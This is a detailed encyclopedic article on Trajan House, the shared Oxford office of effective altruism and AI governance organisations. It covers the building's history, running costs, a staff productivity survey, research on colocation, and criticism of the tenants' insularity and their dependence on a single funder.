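# Trajan House, Oxford: a shared office for effective altruism and AI governance organisations

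## From Littlegate House to Trajan House, 2005 to 2021

Trajan House is a three-storey office building on Mill Street in Osney, just west of the centre of Oxford. Since 2021 it has been a shared office for organisations connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with given resources. Several of its tenants have worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The charity Effective Ventures ran the building at first. The Centre for Effective Altruism took over in August 2025, according to its *Trajan House current goals and updates*.

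Five organisations played a part in the office's origins. The oldest was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and led until it closed in 2024. Bostrom brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on questions about humanity's future. The main one was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, paid for the first three years out of a much larger gift to the university.

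The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), directed by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, was part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy, like FHI. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to GPI, it described the institute's main purpose as "foundational research" to guide people and institutions that want to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna donate, was also a major funder of FHI.

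The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran the movement's conferences, supported its local groups and maintained its online forum. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers, founded it in 2012, and Max Dalton became its executive director in 2019. Older documents are confusing because the registered charity that contained CEA and several other projects had the same name at the time. The charity has since been renamed Effective Ventures.

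Another project of that charity was the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill had directed since October 2017. Forethought gave academics grants, fellowships and mentoring. It also supported a book MacAskill was writing on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) put Forethought's spending for the year at £625,011, including grants, compared with £14.1 million for the whole charity.

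The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, the study and practice of the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how AI is developed and used. The programme grew into FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university and became an independent organisation. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg attributes the departure to "bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the administrators of the Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and he warns readers that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The early lists of Trajan House's occupants omit GovAI, presumably because it was still part of FHI when the lists were compiled.

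### The office on St Ebbe's Street

FHI spent about its first fifteen years in Littlegate House, a building that housed several small university centres on St Ebbe's Street, across the road from Pembroke College's garden. It shared its early offices there with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was also interested in the ethics of new technology. For the first few years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. In about 2011 it moved downstairs to a larger set of rooms, where Sandberg insisted on having more whiteboards. They covered most of the way round a central room, which staff nicknamed the "whiteboard panopticon".

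In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a blog post written as the institute closed, Sandberg describes how the boards helped research. Someone with a half-formed idea would start a calculation where everyone walked past. Colleagues stopped to criticise it or join in, and this occasionally led to a lasting collaboration. People who did not stop still learned what the others were working on, without a meeting or an email. Large boards worked better because people wipe small ones too soon. A board in someone's own office was useful, but it drew in far fewer collaborators than one in a common room. This is one enthusiast's recollection of how sharing a room could produce research, and nobody seems to have counted the papers that began this way.

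Open Philanthropy granted FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. In 2018 the institute also started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Desks went wherever they would fit, and latecomers to research meetings stood. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), the journalist Tom Ough describes more than a dozen people gathering for vegan lunches in a kitchen with room for about six. Sandberg's history includes a floor plan from October 2019, captioned "the point of maximal density". Sandberg also recalls mornings when people couldn't reach their desks because others were talking in the corridor.

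Sandberg remembers all this fondly, but the institute had money to hire and nowhere to put people, so it had a clear reason to look for another building.

GPI also had its offices in Littlegate House. According to Idealist's recruitment profile *The Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI shared its office with CEA, and the two ran a joint project, the Global Priorities Project, on how to set priorities in policy. So these groups already practised colocation, the placing of separate organisations in one building so that their staff share space and meet often, before they had a building of their own.

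They also shared people. Ord was a senior researcher at FHI and a trustee of the CEA charity. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, was also a trustee. Two members of FHI's original AI governance team, Jade Leung and Laura Pomarius, had joined the charity's senior management by 2021, Pomarius as assistant director of Forethought. The organisations were already close before Trajan House, which limits how much the shared office can be credited with bringing them together.

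### Ideas older than the building

The work that made these groups well known also came before the move. Bostrom published the paper that set out the concept of existential risk in 2002, three years before FHI existed, so it predates even the Littlegate House office.

*Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the danger from AI that far exceeds human ability, is a better test of what the old office contributed. Bostrom had started a book on existential risks in general in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing. A study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, and its members wrote papers that came out of the discussions. Participants in an FHI conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript. This suggests that nearby colleagues helped with the book, though probably more as readers than as company. Bostrom tended to work at night, behind a closed door. Tanya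 Singh, who joined FHI in 2017 and was for periods his executive assistant, told Ough that she had knocked on that door only seven or eight times in five years.

The Governance of AI Program followed in 2017. Researchers at FHI had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety would not be enough, since someone would still have to ensure that developers and governments used it. In 2019, Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall used palaeontological evidence to estimate an upper limit for the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. The limit was low enough to make a strong case that the larger risks are human-made. FHI launched Ord's *The Precipice* on 6 March 2020, two weeks before lockdown. Sandberg calls it the first book-length treatment of existential risk for a wide audience.

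Ideas like these also help to explain why a movement that began with global poverty wanted FHI for a neighbour. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill, then a graduate student, met for coffee and talked about giving for five hours. That conversation led to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. Ord's own search for such charities had led him to neglected diseases in poor countries. Bostrom had meanwhile argued in "Astronomical Waste" that the future could hold so much happiness that even a delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss, and extinction would forfeit all of it. Greaves and MacAskill later drew on that paper in making the case for longtermism. People who accept the argument tend to put reducing existential risk, which had always been FHI's main concern, among their top priorities. By the end of the 2010s it was also the leading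 concern of a good part of effective altruism.

### Half the building each

According to *Trajan House*, an undated notice from the University of Oxford's estates office, the university was leasing about half the building for FHI and GPI, and CEA was leasing the other half. Forethought shared CEA's half as a project of the same charity. Open Philanthropy made two grants towards the shared office. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review* (2020) mentions that CEA's own operations staff led its move.

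The estates office gave two reasons for the move: FHI and GPI would get the extra space they needed to expand, and they would be able to collaborate more closely, although they already shared a building. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (2020), written before anyone had moved in, reported that the managers expected better staff wellbeing, productivity and recruitment at CEA, Forethought, EA Funds (the charity's grant-making project), FHI and GPI.

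Descriptions of the building's past conflict. SBID Awards' *Global Research Headquarters*, the design firm Forrestfield's entry for an interior design prize, describes it as a "re-modelled education building". Houzz's *Centre for Effective Altruism Oxford University*, a project description on a home-design website, calls it an "unloved 70's office building".

Bellerbys College, a private boarding college for international students aged 14 to 19, occupied Trajan House until it closed its Oxford campus in August 2017, the Oxford Times reported about two years later. By then the building was empty apart from some furniture and had a weekly maintenance visit. The planning history is consistent with this, as a December 2018 notice preserved in the Oxford Civic Society's *18/03058/VAR* (2018) refers to an earlier permission that added business use to the existing educational use. Both descriptions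 of the building can therefore be true, since it could have been a 1970s office block that became a school and then returned to office use. The 1970s date comes only from the Houzz description.

Forrestfield names three clients, CEA, FHI and GPI, and gave each its own "hub". They shared the reception, café, conference rooms, showers and events space, and the firm wrote that the layout "encourages the incidental exchange of ideas". Plants hung from the ceilings, and the lighting changed with the time of day. The firm's figure of 250 square metres across three floors is probably a mistake, since the building was meant to hold several organisations, one of which had recently had 40 staff.

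The cost is also uncertain. The Houzz description gives a range of £500,001 to £750,000, which may cover only part of the work, while the charity's trustees recorded £1.95 million of additions to leasehold improvements and office equipment in the year to June 2021. The move and refit cost more than the trustees had planned. At the start of that year, the charity held about £2.4 million for FHI and £0.5 million for GPI, the two university institutes. By the end of the year, both funds were in deficit. The trustees cited the overrun and expected a major donor to cover the deficits.

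FHI and GPI probably moved into the building in late 2020 or early 2021, later than planned and with many of their staff still working from home. The estates office had expected them to move "by the end of November", almost certainly in 2020, given when the charity spent the money. In December 2020 CEA's managers were still writing of a move that month, and they listed a delay to the new office among the reasons for an underspend. Sandberg dates FHI's move to 2021. The trustees reported only that FHI and GPI had completed their moves within the financial year that ended on 30 June 2021.

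By then FHI had less need for room to expand, because the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. When its researchers returned to work together, Ough writes, they found rooms not much more spacious than the old ones, with cardboard boxes that stayed unopened for months. The new office had no equivalent of the whiteboard room. Its windows looked out on a graveyard, and Bostrom took to calling the place "Corpsewatch Manor".

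## The full building and the case for sharing it, 2021 to 2022

By 2022 about 80 people worked at Trajan House, roughly twice as many as FHI had employed at its peak. The Centre for Effective Altruism's job advertisement *EA Hub Office Manager* lists seven tenants. CEA, FHI, GPI and Forethought had been in the plan from the start, and GovAI was now there under its own name. The newcomers were Our World in Data, which publishes charts and research on global problems such as poverty and disease, and the Global Challenges Project, which worked with university students.

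A few more people had desks in the building but worked for organisations that were not tenants. These included Rethink Priorities, a research organisation; the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing; the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which campaigns against lead paint; and Open Philanthropy, the office's main funder. People working on problems as different as human extinction and lead poisoning could therefore meet over lunch, though they probably still had much in common, since CEA's advertisement calls the whole community "EA professionals".

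A later description from the Centre for Effective Altruism suggests that most people worked in private offices or at assigned desks in rooms of three to seven. There were also open areas and some desks for visitors. Another advertisement, the Centre's *Operations Team*, offered recruits free vegan food, a gym, showers, good monitors and the chance to network with the building's other occupants.

The organisations met mainly in the cafeteria. Sandberg recalls that one of the key ideas behind it was to get people from different organisations, and visitors, talking to each other. People still missed the vast whiteboards of Littlegate House, which lunch conversations did not fully replace because only the people at the table could hear them. FHI also had a nap room, but regulations prevented its own members from using it.

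### Running the office

Jonathan Michel became the office manager in 2021, after running a local effective altruism group for several years. At first the only other office staff were university employees who looked after reception and facilities. Two assistants joined in 2022, shortly before Michel became CEA's head of property and began looking for a successor.

Michel estimated that he spent 40% of his time improving and expanding the office's set-up, 20% on its culture and community, including events, and 20% on requests from users, such as for a laptop charger or a spare copy of *The Precipice*. He spent another 15% managing the assistants and dealing with the facilities staff, and the last 5% on requests for space from people and organisations.

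Much of this was ordinary office management. Michel got several quotes for improving the cafeteria's acoustics and gave caterers a trial before negotiating a contract with one. He changed food orders and bought gym equipment in response to feedback. He also set up desks for new arrivals, helped with dinners for a conference in Oxford and kept a stock of materials for retreats.

Michel wished he had organised more social events and made it easier for others to do so. He also wanted more quiet rooms, better security and more interviews with users. He spent half as much time on the work most directly aimed at bringing tenants together as he did on the set-up, though the two overlap, since people talk more easily in a cafeteria with good acoustics.

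### Why share an office?

The simplest argument for the office was that it saved time. Someone who doesn't have to find lunch, order a monitor or fix a meeting room can spend that time working. Michel thought a very good office also removed smaller distractions that people had not realised they could avoid.

Pleasant surroundings might also attract and keep staff. Michel compared the office to any other job perk, with the added benefit that people who are happy at work may stay longer. One community organiser had thought Michel was wasting his talents on office management, but changed their mind after working at Trajan House for a while and arranged to move to Oxford to work there permanently. This is a single case, and the organiser already worked in the movement.

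Neither argument requires separate organisations to share a building, because a large employer could provide the same lunch and gym. But sharing makes them affordable for small groups, which could hardly each hire a caterer and an office manager. It also means a new organisation doesn't have to sign a lease before it knows how many people it will employ.

The expected benefit that depended most on sharing the building was conversation. CEA wanted the building to help "new ideas and collaborations to arise", and its office manager was to encourage social norms that led people to share information. Visitors were part of this, and the manager also looked after their accommodation and tried to make the building a good place for seminars and retreats. FHI also had many guests of its own. Photographs in Sandberg's history show it discussing nuclear winter and other food crises in October 2021 with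 a team from ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. A month later it held a joint meeting, partly online, with the AI Objectives Institute, which Sandberg had co-founded.

### Six extra hours a week

Early in 2022 Michel asked the office's users roughly how many extra productive hours a week they got from working there. They could give either a single figure or a range they were 80% confident contained it. Fifty people replied, and the average was 5.9 hours.

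Michel multiplied this by the number of regular users, which he put at between 50 and 80, and arrived at more than 400 extra hours a week. Those user numbers give a range of 295 to 472 hours, and reaching 400 takes at least 68 users. He valued an hour at $50, which gave more than $1 million a year. Over 50 working weeks, the range is about $0.74 million to $1.18 million. CEA's staff had 25 days' holiday plus bank holidays, so their working year was closer to 45 weeks, which lowers the range to about $0.66 million to $1.06 million.

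He thought $50 an hour was much too low. It was more than CEA paid for his own former job, which it advertised at £45,000 to £58,000, or very roughly $31 to $39 an hour. Using a higher figure therefore means assuming that the work is worth considerably more to the world than it costs in wages. Many people in the building believed this, but the survey could not test it.

Michel warned that such numbers should be treated with caution, and the 5.9 hours calls for more caution than the dollar value. Respondents estimated how much they would have done somewhere else, which none of them could observe. People who disliked the office had probably stopped coming, and those who loved it may have been more likely to reply. There was no comparison group, and a few very high answers could have raised the average.

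The question also didn't specify what the office should be compared with. CEA described itself as a remote team, so some of its staff may have compared it with working at home. Someone from FHI may have compared it with Littlegate House, which had good whiteboards but too few desks. An office can easily be worth six hours a week compared with working at home but almost nothing compared with another decent office.

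The survey also measured hours, although much of the case for sharing the building rested on collaboration. The two can conflict, since a long lunch that eventually leads to a joint paper may feel like a lost afternoon at the time.

### The cost

Open Philanthropy paid for a good part of the office. In 2020 it recommended two grants totalling $776,271 to the university and CEA for the new premises. The members of its committee on effective altruism grants set the amount by pooling their judgements, rather than from a published estimate of what the office would achieve. In 2022 it added £1.5 million (about $1.84 million) for the space that FHI shared with other organisations working on longtermism.

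Open Philanthropy recommended two smaller grants for "an office space in Oxford", £244,000 (about $320,000) in 2023 and $500,000 in 2024. This was probably Trajan House. If so, the grants bring the total from $2.6 million to about $3.4 million.

Some of the 2022 grant seems to have covered earlier costs. The charity's fund for FHI went into deficit during the refit and was still £650,257 short at the start of July 2022. Over the next year it received £1.62 million and ended with a balance of £249,403, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. The size and timing of that income are consistent with the grant.

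The running costs are harder to work out because the charity's accounts do not list lease payments separately for its two offices, events venue and visitor accommodation. The charity owned the venue and the accommodation, so the payments were probably mostly for the offices. The figures below come from the same accounts and from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*.

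| Year to 30 June | Lease payments | Future lease commitments at year end | Rent within central support costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £858,789 | £1,853,783 | £481,485 |
| 2024 | £902,345 | £3,472,160 | £300,634 |
| 2025 | £822,778 | £55,261 | £530,811 |

The last column is probably part of the first, with the rest charged to individual projects. Commitments almost doubled in the year to June 2024, which suggests that the charity signed or extended a lease. They then fell to almost nothing because the charity transferred one lease during the following year and another soon after that year ended. The second transfer fits CEA's takeover of Trajan House in August 2025.

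The refit was a further cost. The charity spreads the cost of improvements to leased buildings over the life of each lease, and the charge for the year to June 2025 was £382,062. Two of the charity's funds are named after the building. "Trajan Visitors", which held a grant for the building's programmes and operations, received £301,282 in the year to June 2024 and spent almost none of it. The following year, £283,341 left the fund, apparently as a charge for central services. "Trajan OAISI" received £9,091 in the year to June 2025 to provide desk space and room bookings for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative.

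At the exchange rate for the 2022 grant, the lease payments for the year to June 2023 come to about $1.05 million. That is close to the top of Michel's range, without counting the refit, food or staff. This doesn't show that the office lost money, because the payments include a second office and leave out the university's half of Trajan House, and the tenants would have needed desks somewhere anyway.

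A fairer test compares the value of the extra hours with the extra cost. At $50 an hour for 50 weeks, 5.9 hours a week are worth $14,750 a year per person. If the survey was right, Trajan House was good value as long as its annual cost per person exceeded that of the plainer office that people would otherwise have used by less than $14,750. CEA and Effective Ventures have not published that difference in cost.

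### Do neighbours work together more?

Researchers have studied the effect of proximity elsewhere, with much better data than exist for Trajan House. The effect is hard to measure mainly because people who expect to work together often choose to sit together. In a simple comparison, partnerships that had already begun, such as the one between FHI and CEA, would look like effects of the building.

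Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying Jussieu, a university campus in Paris. After a 1996 report on the dangers of asbestos, the French government ordered its removal from public buildings. Over 17 years, the campus's laboratories moved to new rooms in five waves, often at short notice and with little say over where they went, so many ended up with neighbours they had not chosen. Catalini compared how often pairs of laboratories worked together before and after they moved closer or further apart, relative to other pairs.

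The study was designed to test whether proximity mainly helps people find collaborators or mainly makes joint work easier once they have found them. If it mainly helps people find each other, collaborators who have already met should lose little by moving apart, but if it mainly makes the work easier, moving apart should undo the gain.

Pairs of laboratories that moved to the same location became 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. Separating laboratories that had been neighbours had no significant effect on whether they worked together. The gain came mostly from laboratories that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, for instance because their members didn't attend the same conferences or read the same journals. Matt Clancy, who reviewed this evidence in a newsletter on innovation research, concluded that being near each other matters a lot for starting a relationship and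 much less for keeping it going.

Among pairs that collaborated, those in the same place were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, but they also took on more weak projects, presumably because it takes little effort to try out a poor idea with the person next door. Neighbouring laboratories gradually became more alike in their topics and the literature they cited.

This is good evidence that sharing a building can create partnerships, but Trajan House was less likely to do so than Jussieu. FHI, GPI and CEA were already close, so their staff hardly needed introducing. Gains were more likely between people who had not known each other before, such as a data researcher at Our World in Data and a biosecurity specialist at FHI. Papers are also a poor measure for CEA, whose main work was not research.

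Catalini calls sharing a location "an expensive way to lower search costs" and suggests that shorter meetings may have some of the same benefits. In an experiment Catalini cites, Boudreau and colleagues put randomly chosen scientists from one university in a room together for 90 minutes. Those who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Regular seminars and retreats might therefore have achieved part of what Trajan House was for, for much less money.

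*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) is closer to the Oxford case because it concerns separate organisations in one building. The study followed 251 startups in a five-storey shared workspace in the United States for two and a half years. Managers filled vacant rooms from a waiting list, so the startups had little choice of neighbours. The researchers measured walking distances on the floor plans and recorded when a startup adopted a web technology that another on its floor already used.

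Startups influenced each other only within about 20 metres. Beyond that, being on the same floor was no better than being on different floors. *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary from the NBER, the American research body that circulated an earlier version of the study, puts the increase in the chance of adoption at roughly 3 to 3.5 percentage points within 20 metres. At 21 to 30 metres, the chance rose only where the startups had access to a common area such as a kitchen, and the increase there was just over 4 percentage points.

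Proximity mattered less for startups that were already similar. The gains were largest between dissimilar startups whose staff attended the same social events. Startups also did better at raising early investment when their surroundings were moderately diverse, but only if they socialised.

Adopting web software is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about a research question, so the 20-metre limit may not apply to philosophers. Still, the study supports the decision to put effort into the cafeteria, because in a three-storey building where most people work in small rooms, lunch may be the only time they meet anyone from another floor. The study also gives some support to Michel's wish for more social events.

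How much the tenants could gain from one another depends on what counts as similar. Their jobs and disciplines ranged from moral philosophy to event planning, but they belonged to the same movement, shared many assumptions and often had the same funder. Judging by the evidence from the startups, people at the edges of this group who came to lunch would have gained the most from sharing the building.

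### A second office

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for a project manager to oversee the refurbishment of a second office in the centre of Oxford, for about 150 to 200 people. It said Trajan House had been "a great success" and didn't have room for everyone who wanted to join. The two offices together would have held perhaps 230 to 280 people, about three times the number at Trajan House.

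In its advertisement for Michel's successor, the Centre for Effective Altruism called the second office "tentative". It described the office as already located in the city centre, yet the successful candidate would also have to look for properties in Oxford and be comfortable with decisions worth millions of pounds.

The city-centre office probably never opened. The charity's accounts for 2024 and 2025 list two offices without naming either, so the second could be the one in the city centre. But the accounts show funds for other shared offices and none for this one. One of those others, in London, may be a clue to what happened. In the year to June 2023 the charity recorded £3.35 million for a shared London office and the same amount as spending. It also listed the same sum among its debts, as grants to be returned.

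FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had donated to the charity, went bankrupt in November 2022. The charity's income fell from £62.0 million in the year to June 2023 to £31.7 million the year after. Demand for desks also fell, and in 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising space at Trajan House for three to five more organisations.

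## The charge of insularity and the replies, 2022 to 2026

Most published critics of effective altruism criticise the movement as a whole, or FHI, and only a few mention the building on Mill Street. Three American magazines carried attacks on the movement between September and December 2026, and none of the complaints described here depends on organisations sharing an office in Oxford. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, complained of the "excesses" of a "techbro creed". Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the movement had given Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, pointed out that the movement's members had not invented cost-effective philanthropy.

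Knutsson (2022) comes closer to criticising Trajan House, blaming "Oxford-style" effective altruism for a turn for the worse. But the criticism is of a group of moral philosophers and their ideas, both of which were around well before the office opened.

The Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford’s ‘effective altruism’ dream* calls Trajan House "a hothouse for futurist thinking and utopian research". It says little about what went on inside, and it describes the building as university-owned, although the university was only a tenant. The article quotes a Guardian report that FHI had inspired "a cult-like following" which may have put off Oxford's philosophers and administrators. That criticism is about FHI, which was famous long before it moved to Trajan House.

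Insularity is the tendency of a group to hear, hire and fund mainly people who already share its views. It is the fault that a shared office could most plausibly make worse, since the Paris laboratories that became neighbours grew more alike. The charge contains several claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Who gets a desk

One claim is that the office picked its tenants for their outlook. Its backers were fairly open about this. Longterm Wiki's record of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant is titled *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) describes Trajan House in its accounts as "dedicated to promoting the ideas, research, and giving in effective altruistic causes". The Centre for Effective Altruism now describes the office more broadly, as a place for people working on "humanity's most pressing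 challenges".

FHI and GPI were partly trying to work out which problems matter most, so people who reject the movement's way of answering that question would have been useful neighbours. Choosing tenants for a common purpose is normal, but it suits organisations that have already settled on a problem, such as a cancer institute, better than those still deciding which problems matter. The managers do not appear to have published a list of the organisations that applied for space and failed to get it, which would show how strictly they selected tenants.

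Our World in Data is the obvious counter-example, since it works on poverty and disease and has readers with a wide range of views. The people from the Lead Exposure Elimination Project also had different aims from FHI's. Such neighbours could challenge a researcher's choice of problem, but were less likely to challenge the assumption that one should compare problems and put the most important first. Our World in Data has since left, so this reply is weaker for the office today.

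Another reply to the charge is that the office hosts visitors. The Centre for Effective Altruism invited people to apply to spend a few days or weeks there in June 2026, when it planned to have more speakers, visiting organisations and social events. It timed the visits to follow EA Global in London, the movement's conference, so they are convenient mainly for people already in the movement.

According to Sandberg's history, FHI members gave technical support to the pharmacology department and attended demography workshops, insurance conferences and events for investors. They also hosted artists and foreign civil servants who wanted to set up their own research institutes. Much of this probably happened before 2021, because FHI had been shrinking since the hiring freeze, but it is still evidence against the charge that FHI was insular.

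### One main funder

The claim about money is the best supported. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) lists the loss of major donors among its main risks and says it depends on Open Philanthropy "for a majority of its funding". Open Philanthropy provided £7.1 million of the charity's £12.1 million income that year, or 59%. The year before, it provided £14.4 million, or 45% of income.

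These percentages probably understate the dependence. The charity's income included donations it collected for other charities through EA Funds and the Giving What We Can donation platform. Excluding those two funds, Open Philanthropy's share was about three-quarters in both years, assuming none of its own money went into them.

Most of the tenants shared this dependence. In July 2023, five of the seven tenants in the 2022 list (CEA, Forethought, GovAI, FHI and GPI) had funds in the charity's accounts. Our World in Data and the Global Challenges Project did not. A tenant that fell out with Open Philanthropy could therefore have lost part of its budget, and its office depended on the same donor. The charity's trustees said they expected "ample warning" before any such cut.

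Having one funder does not prove that the funder decided what people thought. FHI's early experience even suggests that more donors can mean less freedom. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that the reinsurance company Amlin once paid for part of FHI's work and required insurance-related research in return. Later donors attached fewer conditions. This is a good reply about the choice of topics but a weaker one about criticism, since a researcher free to choose any topic may still hesitate to write a paper on the donor's mistakes.

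An outside critic made a similar point in September 2022, before the crash of FTX. Writing under the pseudonym Sven Rone, the critic warned that relying on very rich donors, such as FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, conflicted with the movement's commitment to "high standards of rationality and critical thought" (quoted in Carmichael, 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*).

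For a while Bankman-Fried had looked like the solution to dependence on Open Philanthropy. Ough writes that in the summer of 2022 it seemed as if every other person at Trajan House was travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning large donations to longtermist projects. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

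This is the best anecdote about the building itself that supports the charge. People who had lunch together every day became excited about the same donor, Bankman-Fried, and one of the few doubters was a founder of the movement whose job didn't depend on the new money. But Bankman-Fried also fooled professional investors and many customers with no connection to Oxford, so believing in him is weak evidence of insularity.

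The latest version of the argument about money concerns the movement rather than the office. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes effective altruism as "a self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry". Its main evidence is the spending of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). In 2025 nearly $490 million of the funder's roughly $840 million in grants went to long-term and existential risks, mostly to AI safety, while global health and development received about $150 million. Jacobin argues that nobody has a workable plan for making AI safe, that the field is no longer short of money, and that the grants mainly support a community through its conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

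The figures show which causes the funder preferred, but finding out how much of the money went to people already in the movement would require going through the grants one by one. An AI safety grant can go to a university laboratory with no connection to effective altruism. If AI safety is a hopeless cause, grants to people outside the movement would be just as wasteful.

Effective Ventures' own grants don't fit the description very well either. In the year to June 2024 it gave £10.1 million to institutions, including about £3.1 million to Nutrition International and Malaria Consortium combined. Some of this money presumably came from donors who had picked those charities themselves.

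### Friends, partners and trustees

Critics also say that colleagues, friends and grantmakers are often the same people. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) had three trustees in the year to June 2025, one of whom, Eli Rose, worked at Open Philanthropy. So did Claire Zabel, a trustee until March 2024. According to the accounts, both had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about the charity's projects. Another trustee had been co-director of Effective Altruism Germany, which received £425,508 from the charity that year, though the trustee took no part in the decisions to fund it.

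The charity also paid the partner of one of its key managers £47,020, first as a consultant and then as an employee. Smaller sums went to a former trustee's partner and to companies that a former trustee and a former manager owned or partly owned. These payments totalled less than £60,000, in a year when the charity spent £28.9 million on its activities.

The charity replies that it declares its conflicts of interest. It keeps a register of them, and every board meeting opens with a request to disclose any new ones. This is a reasonable safeguard against people misusing money, but it does less about insularity, because a group of friends can declare every connection and still hear from hardly anyone else. The Oxford Clarion adds that the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, found that the charity had not monitored its conflicts of interest with FTX.

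Some of the friendships began long before Trajan House opened. When Sandberg joined FHI in 2006, he lodged with Bostrom in the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's Oxford house. Bostrom had the main bedroom and collected the rent.

A few people from Open Philanthropy had desks at Trajan House, so someone deciding on grants could have lunch next to someone whose salary depended on those grants. A funder can learn a lot this way about how a project is going, including much that would never appear in a written report. It is also harder for a funder to turn down someone they see every day, and an applicant in another city does not have that daily contact. There is no public evidence that a conversation at Trajan House changed a grant, but it would be surprising if grantmakers had learned nothing from their neighbours.

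### Criticism from inside

People whose jobs, desks and friendships all come from the same network may keep their doubts about it to themselves. After the collapse of FTX, Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, criticised the movement in an article for Vox, and she also proposed reforms. When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* shared the article on one of the movement's forums, a commenter called JWS replied that it contained "some very legitimate concerns" and "a few potshots". JWS thought it would be a shame if Cremer gave up on the community, and hoped that members would act on the points they agreed with instead of only talking about them.

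This harsh critic got a civil reception, but that doesn't show whether the movement was willing to change. JWS evidently had some doubts about that too.

FHI's short contracts gave junior staff a reason to be careful. Sandberg writes in his history that the institute hired people for two or three years at a time because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. He guesses that FHI offered about 30% of them an extension. He defends the practice as a way to take a chance on unusual people, and thinks it favoured those who loved the work over those who wanted a career. It also meant most researchers would soon be looking for another job, often in the same small field.

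Even so, people did criticise those in charge. In August 2021 Cotton-Barratt resigned from FHI in a letter to Bostrom that also went to staff and some of the institute's allies. Ough, who has seen the letter, says it was gentle but made serious complaints that Bostrom delegated badly and had put research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Bostrom considered the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the charge that the group silences its critics.

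However, Cotton-Barratt was leaving, Rone did not use a real name, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote on the movement's forum that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", had already left. This is consistent with people being reluctant to criticise a network they depend on, but there are only a handful of cases, and people who leave an organisation tend to have more complaints about it than those who stay. People may also have argued often and fiercely over lunch, which would have left no public record.

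Ough's article is a small test of whether shared funding prevents criticism. It appeared in Asterisk, a magazine that Open Philanthropy supports, as the article discloses. Asterisk also used to have a fund in Effective Ventures' accounts. Ough still reports the complaints against Bostrom and FHI at length.

### The case for shelter

Some former FHI staff would agree that it was sheltered and say it was meant to be. Sandberg described its method as finding a neglected topic and growing it in "the sheltered FHI greenhouse", an image close to the "hothouse" that the Clarion used as an insult. Once researchers had shown that progress was possible and attracted good people, FHI would let the topic go and start on another.

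The reasoning is that nobody yet agrees on what good work in a new field looks like, so journals and appointment committees will tend to reject it or push it towards something more familiar. Bostrom tried to protect FHI's researchers from this by not requiring them to teach and by putting less and less pressure on them to publish in the usual places.

Some results support this. Owain Evans, an AI researcher at FHI, and two of the institute's research scholars helped create a test of how truthful AI models are. Major AI developers still use it, and use by outsiders is better evidence of an idea's value than approval from colleagues.

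But this defence applies more to FHI than to Trajan House. By the time the building opened, existential risk was no longer an obscure topic that needed protection. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. After GovAI left FHI, it became a tenant in the same building.

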